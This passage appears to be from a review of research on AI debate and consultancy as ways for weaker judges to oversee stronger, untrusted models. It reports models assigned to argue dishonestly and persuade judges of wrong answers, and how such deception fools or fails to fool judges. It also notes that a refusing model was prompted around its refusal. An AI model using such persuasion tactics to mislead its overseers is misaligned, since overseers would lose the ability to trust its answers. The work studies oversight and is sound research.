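| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The results in the first column extend Khan and colleagues' result to two more datasets and a different family of debaters. Every judge still did best when it could read the passage directly, so debate gave even weak judges only some of the information they could have gotten from the text.

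On the other text tasks, debate significantly helped only one judge, GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037). This isn't strong evidence, since a standard correction for testing four judges would require a p-value below 0.0125. Kenton and colleagues treat GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used newer models to revisit problems that the judge can see in full.

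The image result is weak evidence either way because the test had only 128 questions. At that size, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about eight points in each direction, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Gemma 7B's results suggest that a judge can be too weak for debate to help. In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an overview of the team's work, a team member wrote that they did not expect judges to fail to understand the debaters' concepts, given enough time and explanation. They also wanted to align models in stages to keep the gap between debaters and judge fairly small.

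### Why a debate can lower accuracy

A debate can correct a judge's mistakes, but it can also overturn right answers. Suppose it corrects 30% of the mistakes and overturns 10% of the right answers. A judge who is guessing starts at 50% accuracy, gains 15 points, loses 5 and ends at 60%. A judge who starts at 80% gains 6 points, loses 8 and ends at 78%. Hiding a passage puts most judges close to 50%, so debate has many mistakes to correct. When nothing is hidden, a judge may already know most of the answers, which leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overturn.

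Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly to see how the right answer had lost. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge didn't use that information. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the debater, so the same model could miss a flaw as a judge that it had identified as a debater.

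The 12 debates from TruthfulQA went wrong for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in another two, an inattentive judge let the dishonest debater steer it towards part of the question. One of the remaining two failed because the judge made a logical error, and the other because the judge could not check certain facts.

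Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly to blame. Developers tune chat models to answer questions, because users ask for that and benchmarks measure it, and a model probably sees far fewer examples of judging a debate. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under other protocols, which fits this explanation. Showing the judge six worked examples made no significant difference, but six examples are far less than training, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

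Letting the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict didn't help either, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues guess that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters, but they didn't test this.

### When the model chooses its answer

Assigning answers at random is useful for an experiment, but a model in training would normally give its own answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied open consultancy and a new protocol, open debate. In open debate, one debater (the protagonist) defends the answer the model would give by itself, and the opponent defends the other one. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-passage questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

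In open consultancy, the consultant's right and wrong choices convinced the judge about equally. In open debate, the judge accepted wrong choices much less often, but it also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this advantage. Suppose a model answers 100 text questions, 84 of them correctly. If the judge in open consultancy accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, it gives about 77 correct verdicts. If the judge in open debate accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it gives about 75. Consultancy has slightly higher accuracy, but its verdicts carry no information about whether the model was right. Training on them would reward wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, which is also the problem with the imaginary OpenTrust protocol.

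The real results had a similar pattern. On tasks with hidden passages, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy.

For these comparisons, Kenton and colleagues reused the sessions with assigned answers, selecting those in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own. They had still assigned each model its side and told consultants that winning mattered more than complete honesty. A model that chose its own answer might argue differently, and an opponent that agreed with it might concede. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing a version in which both debaters can choose the same answer.

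In the selected sessions, judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers the consultant would have chosen than wrong answers in general. This is probably because questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers at random overstate how easily judges would catch a model's real mistakes.

### Stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues repeated Khan and colleagues' test of persuasiveness with five debaters. Four were the models that had served as judges, and the fifth was Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. They sampled 512 pairings across the tasks, let each debater make only an opening statement, and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

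When the passage was hidden from the judge, debaters with higher ratings produced more accurate verdicts. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less across debaters, perhaps because the judge depended less on them. All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew with a debater's rating, but here it seemed to do so only when the passage was hidden. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect small and doubt that the earlier finding holds reliably beyond QuALITY.

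The ratings also have weaknesses. Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models rate text from their own family more highly. Each debater also made only one statement, so the test measured how well debaters present a case but didn't test their rebuttals.

Choosing the best of four arguments appeared to raise Gemini Pro 1.5's rating, but it didn't make judges noticeably more accurate. Three rounds also worked no better than one. Kenton and colleagues regard both results as mildly bad signs for training, since best-of-N is a substitute for training and debate is supposed to get its strength from rebuttal. But the debater selected the arguments it rated most persuasive, and these may not be the ones that would persuade a weaker judge.

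### Untrained debaters and judges

These debaters had no training in debate, so their strategies may have been far from the optimal ones that the theory assumes. Kenton and colleagues add that honesty training may have weakened the dishonest side, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and made debate look better than it should.

The judges' lack of practice would have the opposite effect. Kenton and colleagues expect that limited training in judging debates might let debate beat direct answering. Their experiment can't show which bias is larger. They also caution that a small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was far from superhuman at many things, so the study doesn't show whether people could follow a superhuman debater.

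### Debates about images

Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only one of the four models that could process images, so it had to judge its own debates on the image task. That task had no weaker judge. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) created a gap between debaters and judge by using a judge that could not see the images.

They describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, of debate with images, but Kenton and colleagues' image task came earlier. *A Picture Is Worth a Graph* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had also tried a form of debate on questions about pictures, though its aim was to improve the models' reasoning, not to let a weaker judge supervise them.

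Adhikari and Lapata used four vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Two models debated a question only if they gave different answers, so neither had to defend an answer it didn't hold. Each debater wrote a description of the picture, and the two argued for two rounds. The judge read the descriptions and arguments, scored each claim for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checked the best claims against that debater's own description. Adhikari and Lapata compared debate with open consultancy, in which one model defended its own answer and the judge questioned it.

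The questions came from MMMU and two other datasets, MME and MathVista. The table gives accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another:

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 12.8 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 points |
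| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 points |

The last row is the most useful, because someone who knew that Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the four models could trust it whenever it disagreed with another and be right 55.0% of the time. Debate improved on that by 5.5 points, only 0.6 points more than consultancy did. The large gains in the other rows partly reflect how often those models were wrong initially. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL tended to convince the judge far more often than it was right, while in debate a model's win rate stayed close to its accuracy.

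The judge was "weak" only in that it couldn't see images. It was a text model trained to reason, with 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as each debater. It may have worked out some answers itself from the descriptions. Debate also gave it two descriptions of the picture, while consultancy gave it one. The second description might account for much of debate's advantage, and Adhikari and Lapata report no test in which the judge read both descriptions without arguments.

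Nothing guaranteed that a model's description was true. A model could invent a detail and repeat it consistently, and Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge. In the 2018 digit game, by contrast, every uncovered pixel was genuine, and in hidden-passage debates software can check quotations.

They also trained models on the judge's explanations and tested them on a dataset left out of the training. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had not taken part in the debates, improved from 45.3% to 52.1% on average when trained on explanations from debates, but fell to 43.4% with those from consultancies. LLaVA-OneVision rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy. Consultancy supplied about twice as many examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain debate's advantage.

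These are gains in the models' own answers, which few debate experiments measure. But the models were trained to imitate a larger model's explanations, not to win debates. Some of the improvement may come from imitating a larger model, which could help any small model. That wouldn't explain why explanations from debate were better for training than those from consultancy when the same judge wrote both.

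Neither experiment with a judge used one that was weaker than the debaters and could see the picture. Such a judge might need help using what it sees. *MJ1* (2026), which studies single judges without debate, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 reach only 70–76% accuracy on a benchmark for judging answers that involve images. Having a judge list what it observed in each image and then check claims against that list raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 points on visual reasoning. A weaker judge in a debate could use the same procedure to check the debaters' descriptions against the picture.

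## What a comparison with consultancy shows

Much of the evidence for debate is that judges were more accurate with it than with consultancy, so the strength of that evidence depends on how strong a baseline consultancy is. Experimenters tell consultants to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and this has a large effect on how accurate judges are with consultancy.

### How the share of lies affects accuracy

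Suppose a judge believes an honest consultant 90% of the time and a dishonest one 80% of the time. The judge is then right 90% of the time with the honest consultant but only 20% of the time with the dishonest one.

| How often the consultant is right | This judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always believing the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% | 90% |

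The judge is equally gullible in both rows. If the same judge were right in 75% of debates, debate would beat consultancy by 20 percentage points in the first row and lose by 8 in the second. In the second row, the judge would also be right more often by always agreeing with the consultant.

Real results shift in the same way. The next table recalculates three earlier comparisons, assuming that the consultant was right 90% of the time and that judges reacted to honest and dishonest consultants as they did in the experiment.

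| Experiment | Accuracy, honest consultant | Accuracy, dishonest consultant | Consultant right 50% of the time | Consultant right 90% of the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 88% | 60% | 74% | 85% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| Fleming's replication, GPT-4 Turbo | 97.5% | 32.5% | 65% | 91% | 82.5% |

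The 88% assumes equal numbers of honest and dishonest sessions. Debate loses its ten-point lead over human consultants and falls behind in Fleming's replication. The GPT-4 row moves the other way because judges were better at catching GPT-4's lies than at recognising its honesty. These figures are rough, since judges would probably trust the consultant more if they knew it was usually right.

### Why experimenters assign dishonesty

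As one of the New York University experimenters pointed out in the comments on a 2024 post criticising the baseline, nobody proposed this kind of consultant as a practical way to answer questions. A supervisor who knows that a model is right 90% of the time can get 90% accuracy without supervising it, which isn't possible in a debate with assigned sides. If both protocols start from even odds, their accuracies show how much the judge learned from each, and a difference between them is easier to detect.

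Assigning a model to lie also produces enough lies to study. A model that is right 90% of the time gives only ten wrong answers in 100 questions, too few to tell whether a judge catches half of them or three quarters. A model that seldom lies today may also be a poor guide to later models. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise this objection to experiments in which the model picks its own side. Ordinary consultancy is therefore a reasonable stress test of how well judges cope with lies, though it doesn't measure how often a real model would lie.

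Consultancy also makes judges wary, because they know that half the consultants are lying. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave 192 online participants four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. After chatting with the model, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers. In a second study, again with a model that was right 75% of the time, 106 freelancers researched each question online for about 20 minutes and were right 73% to 74% of the time.

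An experiment can't reveal this problem if the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time, because always agreeing with it then scores no better than guessing. Recchia and colleagues' participants may not have tried very hard, since they spent a median of seven minutes per question in the first study. But the result means that a protocol can beat ordinary consultancy and still be less accurate than simply trusting a good model.

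### Letting the consultant choose

The post that criticised the baseline was Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*. Roger proposed training the consultant in three steps:

1. The model picks an answer.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. A non-expert judge states how likely the answer is to be correct, and the model receives that probability as its reward.

After training, the developer simply accepts whatever answer the model picks.

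Roger argues that the reward limits a dishonest model's freedom to choose which answer to defend. Let c_c be how convincing the best case for the correct answer is to the judge, and c_i how convincing the best case for the incorrect answer is. A model that knows both numbers and has learned to maximise its reward will pick the correct answer whenever c_c > c_i, however small the difference, even if it would otherwise have preferred to lie. In the example above, c_c is 0.9 and c_i is 0.8, so the trained model would be right every time, although the same judge is right only 55% of the time in ordinary consultancy. If the two values were swapped, the trained model would be wrong every time, while the judge would still be right 45% of the time in ordinary consultancy.

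Roger also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose the correct answer is slightly easier to defend on average, but luck matters far more, because either side may happen to find a phrase that the judge likes. Luck then decides most debates, and the judge is right barely more than half the time. In open consultancy, the model can't foresee the luck when it chooses a side, so it always does best to defend the correct answer. The argument assumes that seeing both cases together doesn't change how convincing either is, which Roger admits is unrealistic.

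Open consultancy may have another advantage on questions that need a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to start a calculation that may favour its opponent, while an open consultant can finish it and then choose which answer to defend.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, replied that nothing guarantees c_c > c_i in consultancy. Khan could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and comparing them exposes the bad proof. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work worse than debate for very smart AIs, but said that only experiments could show when and for which tasks this starts to matter.

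The New York University experimenter objected on different grounds. A model in debate training could choose its answer too, so the fair comparison would be between open consultancy and open debate. Roger accepted this, along with the use of ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But ordinary consultancy is not the strongest alternative to debate, so comparing the two is not enough for someone who wants to find the best way to use an untrusted expert.

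Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy trained with reinforcement learning would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY. The open consultancies that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2024 don't test that prediction, because the consultants had not been trained to be convincing. Recchia and colleagues also used untrained consultants, and observe that even this version is hard to beat reliably. The baseline that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 is closer to Roger's proposal, because a model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for a weaker judge's approval. Elasky and colleagues also did not assign sides, arguing that making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse can leave consultancy "artificially weak".

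### Adding a second consultant

In debate, unlike ordinary consultancy, the judge always hears the correct side, can weigh the two cases together, and can read each speaker's reply to the other. Double consultancy removes only the replies. Arnesen and colleagues also tried ensembled consultancy, in which the judge separately rates one consultant for each answer and the experimenters average the ratings.

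| Comparison | What the difference in accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Ensembled against ordinary consultancy | Always hearing from both sides |
| Double against ensembled consultancy | Weighing the two cases together |
| Debate against double consultancy | Having an opponent who can reply |

Even averaging can help a great deal. Suppose that on every question the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 90% after the honest consultant's case and 20% after the dishonest consultant's. The average is 55%, which is above half, so the combined verdict is always correct. Ordinary consultancy counts each verdict separately, so it doesn't use the fact that the honest consultant was slightly more convincing.

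Arnesen and colleagues found that double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate. The remaining gap can include the effect of expecting a reply as well as the effect of the replies themselves. A debater may leave out a claim because they expect an opponent to check it, whereas a consultant has no opponent. In a debate with only opening statements, this expectation is the only difference from double consultancy.

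### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that if debate beats ordinary consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. This is one reason they prefer the agent score difference (ASD), which is log p(true) − log p(false). Here p(true) is how strongly the judge believes an agent defending the correct answer, and p(false) is how strongly it believes one defending the incorrect answer. For the gullible judge, the ASD is log 0.9 − log 0.8, or about 0.12, however often the consultant lies. If the same judge gave the correct answer 75% after a debate, the ASD would be log 0.75 − log 0.25, or about 1.10.

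For their experiments, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite scores. That version simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which makes ordinary consultancy look better than their criticism suggests. When the consultant lies exactly half the time, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is 0.5 + ASD/4. The same formula holds for a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously. So at a 50% lie rate, comparing average probabilities gives the same ranking as comparing rewards for truth-telling. The 55% in the example is a good measure of how much the judge's approval favours the truth, even though it poorly predicts how often the judge of a mostly honest model would be right.

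The new measure is more useful for protocols in which the model picks its side, as in the imaginary OpenTrust. It also allows a comparison with a judge who hears no arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini judging stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The last column shows their scores converted with the formula above.

| Protocol | ASD (squared-error version) | Average probability for the correct answer |
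|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate gained at least 25 points over consultancy but only three to five over the judge alone. One suggested explanation for consultancy's poor results is that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. However, the agents in the one-argument protocol had the debaters' instructions, which said that an opponent would argue the other side. The consultants were instead told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. These instructions could account for some of the difference.

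Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on how well current models can imitate a dishonest model. The measure is also an average, and they suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single successful deception by a superhuman system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Measures that can disagree

Debate studies report four main kinds of result, and a protocol can do well on one and badly on another.

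| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | How often is the verdict right? | Whether the judge is only agreeing with a model that is usually right |
| Calibration | Is the judge right 80% of the time when 80% sure? | Whether the judge learned anything (always answering 50% on even odds is perfectly calibrated) |
| Reward for truth-telling | Does a model gain by defending the true answer? | Whether the model can find the true answer, and whether training works |
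| Accuracy of the trained model | Does training produce more correct answers? | Whether the judge could still catch a lie |

In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read arguments for both answers before chatting with the model. On the questions the model had got wrong, these participants were more accurate than the others, though this analysis was not planned in advance. Yet their Brier scores, which penalise the squared distance between a person's stated confidence and the truth, were worse (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). The participants who saw no arguments trusted the model more, and the model was right three times out of four. Whether the arguments appear to help therefore depends on whether one looks at Brier scores or only at accuracy on the model's mistakes.

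Researchers can also adjust judge accuracy for the share of solutions that are correct. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 is 90% accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which averages the judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The judge who accepts everything scores about 95% on the correct solutions and 0% on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of about 47%. For a similar reason, Kenton and colleagues in 2026 used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how strongly verdicts correlate with the truth. That judge would score zero on it.

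A judge who performs well before training won't necessarily produce a better model. In that 2026 experiment, the judge's approval of a model trained without a critic kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. A judge who is usually wrong, on the other hand, could still improve the model. For example, a harsh judge might accept 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, this judge is right only 28% of the time, but is five times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one, so training on these verdicts could still help. The gullible judge would be right 76% of the time on the same solutions, but would be only 1.125 times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one.

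The harsh judge does much better than the gullible one on the logarithmic version of the ASD (1.61 against 0.12) but slightly worse on the squared-error version (0.16 against 0.20). Which version is the better guide depends on how the training method turns verdicts into rewards.

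## Code and logic problems where the judge sees all the evidence

Code lets experimenters show a judge all the evidence and still keep a large gap in ability, because someone who can't program can read every line of a function without knowing what it returns. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilot experiments in which a New York University team tried this.

### Judges who could not program

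Each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function gives. GPT-4 had written the incorrect output. The judges were five people with no programming experience who had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues, and they could use a search engine. Each pilot had only four questions, and each judge judged two as debates and two as consultancies.

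| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easy (HumanEval) | Harder (APPS) |
| Model that argued | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right verdicts in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right verdicts in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the correct answer, honest consultant | 84% | 66% |
| Average probability on the correct answer, dishonest consultant | 80% | 88% |

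The dishonest consultants fooled almost no judges. In one problem, a function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world", so the correct answer was 0. GPT-4 Turbo, assigned to defend the answer 1, told the judge that the input met the condition "through a unique, conceptual logic embedded within the function". In the second pilot, judges were more confident in the correct answer when the consultant was dishonest than when it was honest.

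Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed the hints. On easy questions, it often still refused or switched to the correct side. It argued more readily on harder questions, but the honest side also made mistakes on those. The team tried to make the dishonest side's lies more concrete by giving it a doctored record of the program's execution, but this helped only slightly.

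The team stopped because it wanted to study experts who can exploit a layperson's ignorance, and these models couldn't. If a judge can detect a lone consultant's lies, debate has nothing to protect the judge from. The team therefore says in its postmortem that the pilots are not a negative result for debate. The pilots were also too small to support one, since a gap of 8 against 10 right verdicts out of 10 would arise by chance about half the time even if the protocols were equally good. But if researchers use this reasoning to discard every setting where consultancy works well, they will be left with the settings where debate has the most room to do better.

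The judges also rarely used the search engine, averaging one or two searches per session, and some searched only for the name of a variable. If a more skilful liar had invented false rules for Python, judges who searched like this would probably not have noticed.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem of bad liars by letting the critic agree with the proposer. The two are copies of one model. After the critic says whether the solution is correct, both write two rounds of speeches for a weaker judge. The instructions for programming problems state that both participants can win. A critic loses if it rejects a solution the judge accepts.

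The baseline is open consultancy by the same proposer. Elasky and colleagues also tried two shorter formats, one in which the judge saw only the solution and one in which it also saw the critic's opening statement. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, which come with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

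On problems that the judge could see in full, Kenton and colleagues found mixed results, and Elasky and Nakasako found mostly negative ones in February 2026. With smaller models, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. The gap was largest when two proposers had both solved a programming problem wrongly. The judge was then right 11% of the time if they debated and 62% of the time if each only defended its own solution. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge was too credulous, assuming that one of two confident debaters must be right. In the later paper, Elasky and colleagues instead blame faulty tests and ambiguous specifications in the programming benchmark, so some of the "wrong" solutions were probably fine. Those flaws can't explain the results on grid puzzles, where debate beat consultancy in only one of eight conditions. For the new experiments, Elasky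 and colleagues dropped the benchmark and used more capable models.

### Scores for the five pairings

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages this score for correct and incorrect solutions:

F1 for one kind of solution = 2 × right verdicts on that kind / (2 × right verdicts on that kind + all wrong verdicts)

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 grid puzzles. After consultancy, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 74 of the correct solutions but rejected only 23 of the 45 incorrect ones. Its F1 was 86.5% for correct solutions and 66.7% for incorrect ones, for an average (macro-F1) of 76.6%. After debate, it accepted all 75 correct solutions and rejected 35 of the incorrect ones, which raised the two F1 scores to 93.8% and 87.5% and macro-F1 to 90.6%. Macro-F1 rose by 14 points and accuracy by only 11 because nearly all the improvement was on incorrect solutions, which were less common.

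The table gives macro-F1 for all five pairings, with 95% intervals for the gain from debate. The last column, calculated from published error rates, shows how the critic would have scored if its own opinion had been the verdict.

| Debater / judge | Problems | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Critic's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 (6 to 23) | 89.8 |
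| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grids | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.7 (6 to 26) | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 (11 to 18) | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 (−1 to 4) | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 (−3 to 3) | 73.5 |

In the three pairings that gained, debate also scored 15 to 19 points higher than showing the judge only the solution, so the result doesn't depend on consultancy being a weak baseline. The extra computing doesn't explain the result either, at least for code, because adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score for the smaller one.

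The wording of the judge's instructions did affect the results. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the program for itself, which sometimes led Qwen3.5-35B to report nonexistent bugs in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, its consultancy score rose from 69.2% to 77.4% while its debate score barely moved, which cut debate's gain over consultancy to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this smaller gain as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

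Replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, reduced the gain further, to 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 points with the simpler one. The 1.9-point gain was not significant. Debate scores stayed between 83% and 85% throughout. The critic seems to raise a weak judge's score to a level that a stronger judge nearly reaches without a critic.

### What the critic and judge must do

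Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

In one example, a program is given two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree (a branching structure of connected nodes) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists. The proposer's program ruled out only sums smaller than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived it again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum can't be less than 5, and rejected the program.

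In a debate between copies of gpt-oss-120B, the critic correctly objected that a program failed on an input of zero, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored the objection. The program printed 4 instead of 1, though the critic misstated what it would print. The judge then drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

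The scores fit what Elasky and colleagues say about critics. In the three pairings that gained, the critic's opinion scored 12 to 20 points higher than a judge who saw only the solution. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic and judge scored about the same, and the gpt-oss critic scored about six points lower than its judge. The models in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for a gain.

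To see whether judges checked claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label transcripts by whether the judge did any work of its own. In the pairings that gained, judges did so in 91% to 100% of correct verdicts after debate, compared with 53% for Qwen3-4B and 31% for gpt-oss-20B. Those two judges checked more often in consultancy (67% and 82%). No human verified Claude's labels, but gpt-oss-20B's drop from consultancy to debate is too large for ordinary sampling error to explain.

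Five pairings can't establish the rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two pairings where the judge seldom checked were also the only two where the critic had no useful advantage, and such a critic wouldn't have helped a careful judge either. The results therefore don't show whether a careful judge is necessary as well as a good critic. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, and they included both sets of grid puzzles. A better test would pair a strong critic with a judge known to be careless.

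### Rebuttals and mathematics

The speeches after the critic's opening had no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. For Qwen3-4B, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, without improving its score. On the grid puzzles, stopping after the opening cut the estimated cost of a Gemini debate from 49 cents to 13. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, where debaters could learn to use them better.

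In June 2026 they added olympiad-style mathematics problems to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their online account of the work. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

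Debate beat consultancy in every row, although the difference for the smallest judge was not significant on related measures. But consultancy did badly here because the proposer's speeches persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. Debate scored about five points higher than showing the judge the solution alone in the larger Qwen pairing, almost the same with gpt-oss, and five points lower in the smaller Qwen pairing. Only the larger Qwen pairing therefore shows that a debate is worth running on these problems.

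The original May version of the same post had called mathematics with graded final answers a poor test of debate. Models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on recent problems they were unlikely to have seen in training. A critic can then expose an error in the reasoning and still be wrong about the answer, and only the answer is graded. Elasky and colleagues suggested grading the steps against a rubric instead, but the June results still use final answers.

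### Is this still debate?

A commenter on the post who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary. The commenter said the protocol sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with some extra help, and that research on supervising untrusted AI needs to test the adversarial case.

The authors agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they hoped to train models under both kinds of rules. In their version, one side gains and the other loses when the proposer and critic disagree. Neither gains when they agree, and both lose if the agreed answer is wrong. These rewards are meant to discourage the critic from approving everything, but the experiments did not train any model on them.

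Other figures in the June post strengthen the objection. When the critic was wrong, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 87.5% to 46.6%. Some of the fall must come from harder problems, since those are the ones critics get wrong. But the post concludes that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion much of the time. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the transcripts, though those rates covered only correct verdicts.

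In the three pairings that gained, a developer could have skipped the judge, asked the critic directly and lost at most about three points of macro-F1. That would be a sensible way to grade answers from a trusted model. But debate is supposed to work when nobody knows whether to trust the model, and a judge who follows an honest critic this closely might also follow a dishonest one. The experiment did not test this because its critics had no reason to mislead.

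The same commenter also doubted the use of macro-F1, which favours judges who accept and reject in balanced numbers. Debate could therefore score higher just by making the judge reject more. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 50%, and one who accepts 90% at random scores only about 40%. The authors' reply to this point is convincing. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, they calculated that random judges with the observed acceptance rates would score 49.8% for debate and 48.7% for consultancy, so the difference in acceptance rates accounts for about one point of the 14-point gap. Plain accuracy also rose, by 11 points in both grid pairings and by 8 in the larger Qwen pairing on code.

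### Wider gaps in ability

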